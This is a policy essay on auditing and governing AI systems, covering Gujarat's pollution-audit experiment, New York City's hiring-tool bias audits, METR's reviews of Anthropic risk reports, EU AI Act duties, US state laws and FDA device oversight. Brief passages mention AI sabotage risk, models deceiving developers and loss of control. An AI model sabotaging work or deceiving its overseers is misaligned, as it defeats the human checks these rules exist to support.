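Duflo and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to other industries. Re-checks worked in Gujarat because a second team could measure the same pollutants with the same equipment. A second auditor could likewise recalculate an AI hiring tool's shortlisting rates from saved records, or repeat a benchmark on a saved version of a model. An opinion about a company's safety culture would be harder to re-check, because two honest auditors might disagree.

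Random assignment also needs enough interchangeable auditors. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment. By contrast, Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people worldwide work full-time on outside safety assessments of frontier AI, and many of them specialise in one risk. The expertise needed to audit hiring tools is less rare, so the Gujarat system would probably suit those audits better.

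Having someone other than the client pay the auditor should be easier to copy. Insurers could pay, or a regulator could run a fund financed by an industry levy. Brundage and colleagues discuss these options without choosing one, and would let the audited company pay for audits below level 3. Given what happened in Gujarat, that threshold seems too high. Re-checks would also be affordable. If a full repeat cost as much as the original, repeating one in five level 1 audits would add $60,000 to $120,000 to the average cost of each.

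The regulator in Gujarat could fine a polluting plant, close it or have its electricity cut off, so plants had a reason to care about an honest report. An accurate audit of an AI system will change little if nobody acts on it. In the experiment, about 30% of the plants filed no audit in a given year, and the new system made no significant difference to that.

### New York City's audits of hiring tools

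Missing audits are the main problem in New York. The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021, Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2021) took effect in July 2023 and was the first law anywhere to require bias audits of commercial algorithms. An employer that uses an automated tool in hiring or promotion must commission an independent audit every year, publish the results and tell applicants about the tool. The employer chooses its own auditor, as the plants did under Gujarat's old system.

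The auditor compares how often the tool selects people of each sex and each racial or ethnic group. The impact ratio is one group's selection rate divided by the highest group's rate. If the tool shortlists 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 0.30/0.40 = 0.75. Under a rule of thumb in US employment law, a ratio below 0.8 suggests possible discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool, although other discrimination laws still apply. The audit doesn't cover age, disability or gaps in employment.

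*Null Compliance* (2024) reports on a search of 391 employers' websites about five months after the law took effect. The searchers, 155 students posing as job seekers, found audit reports from 18 employers (about 5%) and notices to applicants from 13 (about 3%).

These figures don't prove that the other employers broke the law, because each employer decides whether the law applies to it. A tool is covered only if its score is the sole factor in a decision, counts for more than any other factor or can overrule a human's conclusion. Suppose two employers use the same screening tool. One ranks applicants mainly by score, so it has to publish an audit. The other says its recruiters give equal weight to the score, the cover letter and experience, and it publishes nothing. An outsider can't tell the second employer from one that uses no tool or one that is ignoring the law. The study calls this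 situation "null compliance".

Employers have a motive to interpret the law narrowly. The fine is at most $1,500 per violation per day, or $547,500 a year for one continuing violation, and a discrimination lawsuit could cost much more. Consumer Reports' *New Research* explains that an employer with a bad result may therefore prefer to risk the fine. Nearly all the audits the students found reported ratios above 0.8. This could be because employers published good results and withheld bad ones, or because most tools were fair; which is right can't be determined from the published audits.

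More audits appeared later, but Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, found 116 public ones up to November 2024, not many for a city of New York's size. Groves, Metcalf and colleagues, in *Auditing Work*, interviewed 16 experts and practitioners and concluded that the law had not created an effective auditing system, partly because it leaves key terms unclear.

Auditors in New York also have little access. Most employers rent their tools, and *Null Compliance* notes that neither the employer nor its auditor can usually examine the software firm's model or training data. The city has no power over software firms based elsewhere, so the law puts the duty on the employer, which knows least about how the tool works. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) adds that the rules leave auditors to decide how to get access, what evidence to collect and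 how to interpret it.

The city's guidance lets a software firm pool data from several employers for a single audit. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) objects that this hides differences between jobs. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for each of two jobs. For the first, the tool shortlists 50 men and 30 women, and for the second, 30 men and 50 women. Each job has an impact ratio of 0.6. When the data are pooled, the tool has shortlisted 80 men and 80 women, and the ratio is 1.0.

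In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of how the city enforces the law. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the review called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised the handling of complaints and the accuracy of the city's compliance checks. According to *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), a compliance guide, the comptroller's staff examined 32 companies and found 17 possible violations that the city's agency had missed, while the agency had found one. If that is right, employers' discretion explains only part of the missing audits, and some employers may have ignored the law.

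The agency has agreed to adopt most of the comptroller's recommendations, according to Timko and Schmidt in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. More active inspections would help, because the city has relied on complaints from applicants who often don't know that a tool scored them. But inspectors will still depend on the same definition, and on whatever an employer tells them about how its recruiters use the scores.

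### Auditing how a system was built

A bias audit covers only a tool's results. Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, propose that outsiders also examine how an organisation chose, built and tested a system, preferably while the organisation can still fix mistakes. They call this "assurance" and reserve "audit" for checks on results, usually after launch.

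The assessor interviews everyone from managers to affected people, collects data and documents, and rates each stage of the work on a four-step scale from "lagging" to "industry-leading". The assessor then gives the whole system one of four grades. The lowest is for systems the assessor did not have enough access to judge, so a company can't improve its grade by withholding evidence. Auditors in New York who never saw the software firm's model would presumably have to give many hiring tools that grade.

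Kim and colleagues tried the method on two systems. At a large private company, they interviewed four people about a tool for labelling business documents, which the company had already abandoned. Managers had wanted to show that they were doing something with AI, and the designer said the team had ended up "building something that no one was asking for". At a public agency, they interviewed seven people about a system for allocating housing assistance. One employee who would use it wanted to know how it affected people in need of housing, but had no way to find out.

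A bias audit would not have found either problem. But the researchers collected no data on how well the systems performed and interviewed no one in need of housing, so they tested only part of their method. They also interviewed six experts found through professional contacts. The experts mostly thought the method was sound and usable, but one could not imagine any organisation they had worked with agreeing to outside assurance. The accounting firm PwC, which could sell such a service, helped fund the research.

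### What auditors may publish

Companies usually hire outside evaluators under confidential contracts, which often limit what the evaluators can publish. Brundage and colleagues suggest giving the full report to the company's board, and in some cases to regulators, while the public gets a summary the auditor has confirmed is fair.

METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports come close to this. METR (2025) read the public and unredacted drafts of a report that rated the risk of sabotage by two Claude models as very low, and got further evidence from Anthropic in writing and in conversation. METR (2026) reviewed an unredacted report on Claude Opus 4.6 and commented on what Anthropic had removed from the public version, so readers who could not see the missing passages could still learn whether an outsider thought the cuts were reasonable.

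An invited reviewer can still be critical. In May 2026, METR reviewed the part of another Anthropic report that dealt with AI speeding up AI research, and wrote that the report did not adequately support its conclusion (METR, 2026). Among other things, METR objected that Anthropic relied on a staff survey with a small sample and poorly framed questions.

That report contained no specific redactions for METR to comment on. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* explains that the report instead relied heavily on evidence Anthropic had never published, and that METR did not review whether Anthropic was right to leave it out. A company could therefore easily avoid a rule that covered only redactions by summarising its evidence in the report and keeping the evidence private.

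The conflict was sharper in November 2026, when METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. METR used internal data to estimate that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. This is a serious reason, since publication might have increased the risk that METR was studying. But the redaction leaves the public with an estimate that only METR and Anthropic can check. A second auditor with the same access could test the estimate without making the evidence public, much as the engineering colleges re-checked readings in Gujarat.

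### Whether audits should be compulsory

Companies that volunteer for audits are probably not the ones that need them most. A careful company that pays for an audit may also have to delay a product, and a careless company can make the same safety claims without being audited. Customers can press companies to get audited, but this has little effect on a company that sells nothing to businesses. Brundage and colleagues also point out that other industries often introduced compulsory checks only after a disaster. The United States, for example, began requiring approval of new drugs after a medicine killed more than 100 people in 1937.

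One argument against requiring audits is that a small company might cancel a product because it can't afford even a level 1 audit. A sudden legal requirement could also create more work than the few qualified auditors can do properly, and encourage others to sell quick, cheap approvals. Existing laws also contain few specific safety standards for auditors to apply. Many of these laws only require a company to have a safety policy, so a company could pass an audit by following a weak one.

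New York's experience supports the critics, but the city could have avoided much of what went wrong. It could publish all audits in one place, define covered tools by what they do instead of by how much weight employers say they give them, and assign auditors itself. It would have more trouble applying its rules to software firms in other states, but a national law could cover them. Employers would still fear that an honest audit might be used against them in court. Some proposals would protect audited AI companies from certain lawsuits, but Brundage and colleagues warn that broad protection in return for a shallow audit would make almost everyone worse off.

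Brundage and colleagues suggest that governments begin by requiring audits of the AI systems they buy, especially for health and defense. This would create steady work for auditors without burdening every small company, though it would not cover companies that don't sell to governments. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models also allows for the shortage of auditors, since companies that sign it must get outside evaluations only if they can find qualified evaluators.

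## How EU and US law divide the duties

New York City's law relies on one check a year. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, imposes continuing duties on several of the companies behind a product and requires them to share information with one another. Its list of high-risk uses covers the hiring tool, since it includes systems intended to "analyse and filter job applications, and to evaluate candidates".

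Most of the duties for high-risk systems are not yet in force. The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026, days before these duties were due to apply, and postponed those for hiring tools until December 2, 2027. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's copy of the amended text, shows how the duties will fit together.

### The hiring example in the Act's terms

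The software firm is a "provider" because it sells the tool under its own name, and the employer is a "deployer". The company that developed the language model is also a provider, but of a general-purpose model, for which the Act has separate rules. The host, which only runs somebody else's model, does not clearly fit any of the operator roles listed in the Act, which include providers, deployers, importers and distributors.

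Employers in New York City can avoid the city's law on automated employment decision tools by giving a tool's score less weight. In the EU, whether the law covers a tool depends mainly on its purpose. A software firm may conclude that its tool poses no significant risk, but it has to document and register that conclusion, and an authority can overrule it.

### What each party has to pass on

Article 13 requires the software firm to supply instructions with the tool. These must state the tool's purpose, the accuracy it achieved in testing, and any foreseeable circumstances that could affect that accuracy. They must also cover changes the firm has planned, software updates and, where relevant, how to read the logs. The firm must give results for particular groups of people only "when appropriate".

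Article 72 makes the firm responsible for post-market monitoring. After the tool goes on sale, the firm must collect and review data on its performance, from employers or other sources, throughout the tool's lifetime and judge whether it still meets the Act's requirements. The firm describes its method in a monitoring plan, which is part of the documentation it keeps for the authorities. Article 13 does not require the firm to show the plan to employers.

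Under Article 26 of the EU AI Act, the employer must assign competent people to oversee the tool. It must also monitor the tool "on the basis of the instructions for use" and, "where relevant", inform the firm that provides it. If the employer has reason to think the tool endangers health, safety or fundamental rights, the employer must stop using the tool and, without undue delay, tell the firm and the national market surveillance authority, which polices products on sale.

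The employer's duty therefore depends heavily on the firm's instructions. If they tell the employer to count how many men and women it shortlists each month, it must do so. If they only tell recruiters to watch for odd scores, the employer can probably comply without comparing outcomes for men and women. A firm that writes less detailed instructions will get less information back, but it will also have fewer unwelcome findings to act on.

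Comparing applicants by ethnicity or disability is harder, because EU privacy law restricts the use of such data. The amending regulation, the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), added Article 4a, which allows employers to use the data when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. The article does not oblige them to look for bias, and it forbids them to pass the data to other parties. An employer could check its own shortlists by ethnicity but could not send those records to the software firm to pool with other employers' data. Sending only totals might be lawful if nobody could identify an applicant from them.

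The tool must also log events automatically to support this monitoring. The firm and the employer must each keep the logs they control for at least six months. The Act specifies the minimum contents of a log for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in public places, but not for hiring tools. Nothing expressly requires the firm to record which version of the model produced a score. The firm could not record a change that the host had not disclosed, though it could log the results of its own change-detection tests.

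### Serious incidents and complaints

The Act defines a serious incident as a malfunction that leads, directly or indirectly, to one of these outcomes:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

A hiring tool is most likely to cause a breach of fundamental rights. EU equality law covers both direct discrimination against women and seemingly neutral rules that disadvantage them without good reason. Marking applicants down for gaps in employment could be such a rule. One low score would rarely prove a breach, but a pattern across hundreds of applications might.

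Article 73 requires the software firm to report a serious incident as soon as it establishes that the tool caused or probably caused it, and at most 15 days after the firm or, where applicable, the employer becomes aware of the incident. The limit is ten days for a death and two days for disrupted infrastructure or a "widespread infringement". Discrimination by a tool sold in several EU countries could fall under the two-day limit, because the Act's definition of a widespread infringement covers breaches that harm people in several countries. The firm may send an incomplete report and finish it later.

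The firm then has to investigate and correct the fault. It must tell the authority before altering the tool in a way that could obscure the cause. This rule does not bind the host, which could change the model again during the investigation.

The authority has seven days to take appropriate measures. It must also inform the public bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality bodies. These bodies can ask the authority for documents or a technical test of the tool. The authority can demand the firm's documentation and its training and test data, but it can see the source code only if other checks have failed or proved insufficient. If the tool breaks the rules, the firm gets at most 15 working days to correct or withdraw it.

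Applicants can start this process themselves. Employers that use a high-risk system will have to tell applicants so, and anyone with grounds to suspect a breach can complain to the authority. A rejected applicant can also ask the employer to explain the tool's role in the decision.

The Act sets fines for breaches of listed articles of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (or, for small companies, whichever is lower). The list includes the employer's duties but not Articles 72 and 73, so the penalty for a late incident report will usually depend on national law. But a firm with no monitoring or reporting procedures would breach a separate listed duty.

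### Following one fault through the chain

Suppose the hiring tool goes on sale in January 2028, when all these duties apply. At first it shortlists 40% of both men and women. On March 1 the host switches the endpoint to a new version of the model, which gives lower scores to CVs with employment gaps. More women than men have such gaps, and the tool now shortlists only 30% of women.

| What happens | Who has to act | Deadline |
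|---|---|---|
| The host changes the model | Nobody, unless a contract requires notice | None |
| The tool shortlists fewer women | The firm has to monitor performance, and the employer has to follow the monitoring instructions | None for noticing |
| The employer suspects discrimination | The employer stops using the tool and tells the firm and the authority | Without undue delay |
| The employer identifies a serious incident | The employer tells the firm first, then the authority | Immediately |
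| The firm finds that the tool probably caused it | The firm reports to the authority | Immediately, and within 15 days of awareness (2 if widespread) |
| The authority receives the report | The authority takes measures and notifies the European Commission | 7 days for measures, immediately for the notice |
| The firm corrects the tool | Nobody has to tell the women it rejected | None |

The first gap is that the documentation rules do not require a provider that hosts a model to notify customers when the model changes. A model provider must keep documentation up to date for companies that build on its model, but the required contents are items such as the release date, number of parameters and input format. The provider of an openly licensed model with public weights is exempt even from this duty, unless the model poses systemic risk.

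The software firm can get notice only through its contracts. Article 25 requires the firm and the companies that supply its model and other services to agree in writing on the information and technical access the firm needs to comply with the Act. The 2026 amendment added AI models to the list of supplies this rule covers and made breaches subject to the €15 million fine. The Commission's AI Office may publish voluntary template terms for these contracts. A small firm that accepts a large host's standard terms now has a legal argument for advance notice but may have little power to demand it.

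Noticing the fall in women's scores takes data. With the formula used earlier for comparing two periods, an employer would need about 353 men and 353 women for an 80% chance of detecting the difference between 40% and 30%:

$$n=\frac{2.80^2\times(0.4\times 0.6+0.3\times 0.7)}{0.10^2}\approx 353$$

An employer with 100 applications a month, half of them from women, would need about seven months to collect enough applications. By then it could lawfully have deleted its logs from March. A software firm with 50 such customers would have enough in less than five days, provided it knew each applicant's sex. The firm is therefore the party that could realistically notice, and Article 72 requires it to monitor the system, but the Act does not specify what to measure or how often. Where the host supports it, checking log probabilities every hour might have revealed the switch within a day, without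 any applicants' data.

The 15-day limit is also less strict than it looks, because it starts only when somebody becomes aware of a serious incident. A lower shortlisting rate may be due to chance or have a lawful explanation. The employer could spend months in good faith deciding whether the cause was discrimination, and the Act sets no deadline for that decision.

Once the authority is involved, it can get the software firm's logs and documents. If it cannot finish its investigation without information about the general-purpose model, it can ask the AI Office, which must supply what it considers relevant within 30 days. This should work if the model provider released a faulty version, but it may not if the host compressed a model that another company had published, because the AI Office's powers over models apply to their providers.

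The table's last row concerns the women who applied between March and the discovery. The firm has to correct the tool and tell the employer, but the Act does not require either to find those applicants, inform them or reconsider their applications. The women could still sue for discrimination if they found out.

### When an employer becomes the provider

An employer takes over the provider's duties if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of another system so that the system becomes high-risk. For example, a small company whose recruiter pastes CVs into a general chatbot and asks for a ranking has arguably turned the chatbot into a high-risk hiring tool. The company would then need its own technical documentation and monitoring plan, and would have to report serious incidents as a provider.

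The chatbot's provider would have to give the employer documentation, a description of known failures and access for testing. But this duty does not apply if the provider has clearly specified that its product must not be changed into a high-risk system. One sentence in the terms of use could therefore leave the employer with a provider's duties but little of the information needed to fulfil them.

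A substantial modification is a change that the software firm did not plan for in its original assessment and that affects the tool's compliance or purpose. Moving the cut-off score within the range in the instructions should not count, but retraining the tool on the employer's past hiring decisions might. The rule also covers any "other third-party", so read literally, it could make a host that switched the model the hiring tool's provider. A court might well reject that reading, since the host changes the model for all its customers and may not know that one of them uses it to screen CVs.

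### What the 2026 amendment postponed

The European Union delayed the main duties for high-risk uses such as hiring until December 2, 2027, and those for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, until August 2, 2028. Its main stated reasons are that technical standards were late and national authorities were not ready.

The amendment did not postpone Articles 72 and 73, on monitoring and incident reports, although some summaries say it did. It delays only Sections 1, 2 and 3 of Chapter III. Articles 72 and 73 are in Chapter IX, so they keep the general starting date of August 2, 2026 set by Article 113.

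Until December 2027, however, these two articles apply to almost nothing. The rules that classify a system as high-risk have been postponed, and so have the requirements that monitoring is meant to check. Article 111 also exempts tools that go on sale before the postponed rules start to apply, unless their design later changes significantly. The Commission's guidance on monitoring plans is due on September 2, 2027, which fits this reading because the duties for hiring tools begin three months later.

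This exemption may matter more than the delay. According to the amendment's preamble, a firm that lawfully sells one copy of a tool before the deadline can keep selling the same type afterwards without additional obligations. The exemption has no end date for private employers, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030. Firms therefore have a reason to launch before December 2027 and then avoid visible redesigns.

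The Act does not settle whether replacing the language model inside an existing tool counts as a significant change of design. If it does, a software firm could become subject to all the duties without knowing it, because its host switched models without notice. If it doesn't, a tool launched in 2027 could change models repeatedly without ever coming under the monitoring rules. The EU gave companies more time because the standards were late, but that doesn't justify leaving this question open.

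The amendment also weakened the rules on monitoring plans. The original Act required the Commission to adopt a binding template by February 2026. The Commission must now publish guidance with a voluntary template, which the European Union says will let companies fit monitoring to their own organisation. That flexibility is reasonable for small firms, but a binding template could have required every firm to state how it would learn of changes in the underlying model. Without one, authorities will also find it harder to compare plans.

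### Duties of model providers

The EU rules for general-purpose models began to apply on August 2, 2025, and the Commission gained most of its powers to enforce them a year later. Providers of models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

All these providers must document their models, subject to the exception for open models already mentioned. Stricter duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than $10^{25}$ arithmetic operations. Their providers must test the models, protect them against theft, reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay.

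Providers can use a code of practice, published in July 2025, to show that they comply. The code is voluntary, but a provider that does not follow it must show the Commission that it meets the same duties in another adequate way. The code sets deadlines of two to 15 days, depending on the harm, for what the law requires "without undue delay". Signatories also commit to updating their documentation for new versions of a model and to answering requests for information from companies that build on it, normally within 14 days. A software firm can therefore ask a signatory about a change to a model, but only if it already suspects one.

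Since August 2026 the AI Office has been able to request documents, evaluate a model through its API or source code, and ask for changes. The Commission can restrict or withdraw a model and fine its provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. According to Osborne Clarke's text, companies building on a model also have a right to complain to the AI Office about its provider. The software firm could do so if the provider refused to give it the required documentation.

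The 2026 amendment put the AI Office in charge of most AI systems whose developer also made the underlying model. If a model provider sold its own hiring tool, the AI Office would supervise both the tool and the model, and would receive the incident reports. When different companies make the tool and the model, as in the example, a national authority supervises the tool and the AI Office supervises the model. This split matters because the fault began in the model but became visible only in the tool's shortlists.

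The code also divides responsibility within a model provider. Its Commitment 8 requires signatories to assign four tasks for managing systemic risk. A board committee or similar body oversees the risk, and the managers whose work creates the risk own it. A separate executive, such as a chief risk officer, handles support and monitoring, and internal or external auditors provide assurance. The provider must also give the people responsible enough staff, money, computing power and access to information. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) analyses the commitment and gives providers a checklist for assigning the tasks.

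This should make it harder for managers inside one company to assume that somebody else is monitoring a risk. But the commitment covers only systemic risks, and a biased hiring tool is unlikely to count as one by itself. The commitment also applies only within a single company, so the four companies in the example have to divide the work through contracts, without a comparable checklist.

### The United States

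American law has no general equivalent of the AI Act's chain of duties. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of frontier models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, creates a similar duty with a shorter deadline.

| Rule | Who reports | Failures covered | Time limit |
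|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Provider of a high-risk system | Deaths, serious harm, breaches of fundamental rights | 2 to 15 days |
| EU code of practice | Signatories whose models pose systemic risk | Serious incidents involving their models | 2 to 15 days |
| California SB 53 | Frontier developer | Critical safety incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
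| New York RAISE Act | Frontier developer | Similar to California's | 72 hours |

The shorter American deadlines apply to a much narrower set of failures. In California, critical safety incidents include harm from a "catastrophic" risk, meaning one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. They also include deaths or injuries that result from stolen model weights or loss of control of a model, and cases where a model deceives its developer in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely. A hiring tool that rejects too many women would not qualify under either state's law, even if many employers used it.

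Federal agencies have broader duties when they use AI themselves. A White House budget office memo of April 2025 requires them to test "high-impact" systems before use, assess their effects and keep monitoring them, including for changes made after deployment. The category includes tools that screen applicants for federal jobs. Agencies had a year to comply or stop using systems that fell short. The memo is clearer than the AI Act about who must check whether a model has changed: the agency using the system. But it does not bind private employers, and an agency may have no more access to the host's machines than a private employer does.

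Colorado came closest to the European approach. Its 2024 AI Act would have required employers to review high-risk systems every year for discrimination. Developers and deployers that discovered discrimination would have had 90 days to tell the state's attorney general, and developers would also have had to warn the companies using their systems. The legislature delayed the law to June 2026, then replaced it in May 2026. The new law, due to apply from January 2027, drops the duty to run a risk-management programme. It mainly requires companies to tell people about automated decisions, explain unfavorable ones and offer human review.

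Under this approach, the search for a fault would often begin when a rejected applicant asks for an explanation. An applicant can point out that the tool misread their CV, but has no way of knowing that the shortlisting rate for women fell in March. State rules may also change again, because in December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

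## How medicine and banking divide the work

American hospitals and banks relied on models built by other companies long before the first chatbots, and their regulators made different parties responsible for those models. In medicine, the responsibility falls mainly on the manufacturer, which has duties to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for as long as its device is on sale. Banks are responsible for the models they use, and since 2011 supervisors have expected them to validate those models, even when a vendor built one and won't explain how it works.

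### What a manufacturer has to report

The FDA has authorised more than 1,600 AI devices, according to *FDA Contracts Post-Market AI Monitoring Infrastructure* (Yesil, 2026). Suppose one of them is software that looks for bleeding in brain scans and alerts the radiologist. The firm that sells it must tell the FDA if the software may have caused a death or serious injury, or if it malfunctions in a way that would probably cause one if it happened again. The firm usually has 30 days to report, but only five if it has to act quickly to prevent substantial harm to public health. Hospitals and importers must also report certain events. The reports go into MAUDE, a public database. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) notes that this system grew out of rules for hardware such as stents and hip implants.

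Manufacturers also have to run a quality system, which includes collecting feedback, handling complaints and correcting faulty products. In September 2025 the FDA asked for advice on measuring how AI devices perform in real use, including what should trigger a new assessment (Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input on Real-World Performance of AI-Enabled Medical Devices*). Industry groups replied that the FDA should rely on existing controls, which would spare manufacturers a second set of rules (RAPS's *Industry groups urge FDA to use existing controls to monitor AI-assisted devices*). But a complaint procedure starts only when somebody notices a fault, and a radiologist who gets no alert about a small bleed may never learn of it.

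### How much the reports miss

Babic and colleagues found 943 reports on 823 AI devices between 2010 and 2023. Two products, a machine that identifies microbes and a blood glucose monitor with a phone app, account for 594 of them. (The paper also says that fewer than five devices account for over 98% of the reports, but this can't be right, because its own breakdown gives the four largest product types only 82%.) The two products aren't necessarily worse than others, since their makers may report more diligently, and MAUDE, like the public incident databases, doesn't record how often people use a device.

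Many reports also lack basic facts. None of the 943 reports gives the event's location, and 32% have no date, compared with 22% for medical devices in general. Babic and colleagues write that 73% don't say whether the reporter was a health professional, but their counts come to 65%. The database classes two events as deaths, but neither report links the death to the device.

Better forms would not solve the whole problem. Suppose a hospital replaces its scanner, and its bleed-detection software starts to miss 15% of bleeds instead of 10%, which means 30 misses instead of 20 in a year with 200 bleeds. The software is still running as designed, and each extra miss looks like any other, so there is no obvious malfunction to report. Babic and colleagues argue that drift, bias against particular groups and poor performance on rare disorders fit badly into the FDA's categories. Researchers found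 the weakness of Epic's sepsis model in patient records, not in incident reports.

In *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026) searched MAUDE and the websites of 18 European regulators for reports about each of 903 AI devices, 43 of which had been recalled by August 2024. Their data offer a way to test how useful these reports are as warnings.

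| Where the researchers found reports | Devices | Recalled devices |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 826 | 22 |
| European websites only | 25 | 7 |
| MAUDE only | 36 | 6 |
| Both | 16 | 8 |

A hospital that searched MAUDE would have found nothing about 29 of the 43 recalled devices. The manufacturers of some of these 29 may have found the fault themselves before it affected a patient, which is how a quality system should work. The study also matched reports by product name, so it could have missed some. But it counted reports regardless of date, so some of those on the other 14 devices may have come after the recall, too late to warn anyone.

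Published clinical evidence may not help a hospital predict which devices will be recalled. Devices with no clinical performance study had a recall rate of 7.8%, compared with 2.6% for those with one. But in their main finding, which adjusts for other features, Ren and colleagues estimate that devices with missing information about such studies had 1.39 times the recall risk, with a plausible range of 0.84 to 3.52, so there may be no difference.

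Low numbers of reports could also mean that AI devices are safe. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* found adverse event reports for 5.2% of devices and recalls for 5.8%, both lower than for other devices that took the same route to market. In another set of 266 reports, cited in *From model failure to system harm*, 16% described actual harm. But a device that misses more bleeds without anyone noticing would also generate few reports, so these figures can't show whether the devices are safe.

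### Approving changes in advance

*FDA Oversight* (Sandalow, Adams and Loud, 2025) recounts that the FDA built its framework for devices that stay the same. Software often changes, and *From model failure to system harm* cites a finding that 44.9% of FDA-approved radiology AI devices had received new software versions. Under the ordinary rules, a manufacturer that wants to make a significant change has to apply to the FDA again.

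A predetermined change control plan avoids this delay. The manufacturer describes the changes it expects to make, how it will test them and what risks they carry, and the FDA reviews the plan together with the device. The firm in the example might plan to retrain its software on images from new scanners. It could promise to test each new version on 1,000 labelled scans not used in training, and to release only versions that find at least 92% of the bleeds. It could then release a version that passes without applying again. If the firm wanted to extend the software to children, it would have to submit a new application.

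The main benefit for everyone else is that the manufacturer commits to a test before it knows the result, so it can't later choose one that the new version happens to pass. Hosts of language models make no comparable promise to their customers.

However, most makers of AI devices don't use these plans. A research letter covered in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) calls this a "missed opportunity". Some manufacturers may have little need for a plan, since more than half of the radiology devices had no new versions and small bug fixes don't require a new application.

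A plan covers only what the manufacturer changes, so it would not have helped the hospital that bought a new scanner. If the firm had built its device on a hosted language model, the host could replace that model without following the plan, unless a contract prevented it. The FDA is still working out how to regulate such devices. It published a discussion paper on generative AI in August 2026 and took comments until October 19 (Edwards (2026), in *FDA Seeks Input on GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Regulation*). AI is also among its priorities for new guidance in fiscal year 2027 (Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*).

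### What accreditors ask of hospitals

The FDA regulates only some of the AI used in health care as medical devices, as the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) explains. A scheduling tool or a program that drafts clinical notes may never go through FDA review. Hospitals have to look elsewhere for advice on these tools and on how to check authorised devices locally.

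The Joint Commission, the main accreditor of US hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), a nonprofit founded by clinicians, published *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare* in September 2025. The guidance covers administrative tools as well as clinical ones. Under the guidance, a hospital should ask before buying a tool how the vendor tested it and whether the vendor will validate it on a sample that resembles the hospital's own patients. During contract negotiations, the hospital and vendor should also discuss who will monitor the tool.

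After that, the hospital should test the tool regularly, more often if it influences clinical decisions. It should also set up a channel for the vendor to announce updates, so that staff know when to run an extra check. For a hosted model, that channel would also have to carry updates from the host.

This guidance is sensible but not binding, and it doesn't say how many cases a hospital should test, how often, or how much decline it should tolerate. Fierce Healthcare's *CHAI and Joint Commission release guiding document for health systems using AI* notes that the details are due in later "playbooks", which will also form the basis of a voluntary certification. When it announced the partnership, the Joint Commission (2025) hoped to bring good practice to over 80% of US healthcare organisations. Hospital boards will probably take the guidance seriously because it carries the Joint Commission's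 name, even though nothing in it makes accreditation depend on following it. *New Guidance on Responsible Use of AI* (Palmieri, Robertson and Cohen, 2026) still describes it as unclear who in the US has to validate models and who pays when things go wrong.

The guidance also asks hospitals to report AI-related safety events voluntarily to an independent organisation, which shares the lessons without naming the hospital. Hospitals are more likely to admit mistakes on those terms. But other hospitals need to know about the patients, equipment and staff involved to judge whether an AI failure is relevant to them. Removing too much of this context would recreate the gaps that Babic and colleagues found in MAUDE. The organisation could remove the hospital's name but keep the type of hospital and the software version.

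### The FDA's contract with ECRI

On December 3, 2026, the patient-safety nonprofit ECRI announced a more ambitious effort, an FDA contract to monitor the real-world performance of AI-enabled medical devices (ECRI, 2026). Yesil reports that ECRI will form an advisory group of hospitals, analyse over 12 months of data from devices in use, and publish evaluation reports and public dashboards. Hospital recruitment runs until March 2027. If the 12 months start only then, the first full year of data won't be ready before spring 2028.

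This could fill the gap that incident reports leave, because ECRI would measure performance without waiting for complaints. It could also find faults too small for one hospital to detect. If an update to the bleeding software raised its miss rate from 10% to 15%, a hospital would need about 680 bleeds from before the update and 680 from after it to detect the change, by the formula used earlier for comparing two periods. At 200 bleeds a year, collecting the new cases would take more than three years. Twenty such hospitals would have enough in about two months. As with pooled audits of hiring tools, though, a fault at a single hospital might not show in the totals, so ECRI would also have to compare hospitals.

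ECRI's chief executive, Marcus Schabacker, described the contract at a conference in November but did not give its value, a timetable or the names of any hospitals, according to Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026). Hospitals that volunteer are likely to have good records and data staff, and a device may perform differently at hospitals that don't volunteer. The contract creates a way to measure devices but does not in itself give anyone new powers over them.

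Schabacker asked who at a hospital has the authority to take a failing device offline. Requiring a doctor to look at every result isn't enough, because a quick glance doesn't show how often doctors catch serious errors. A hospital also has to decide who can suspend a tool across a whole department and who declares it safe to use again.

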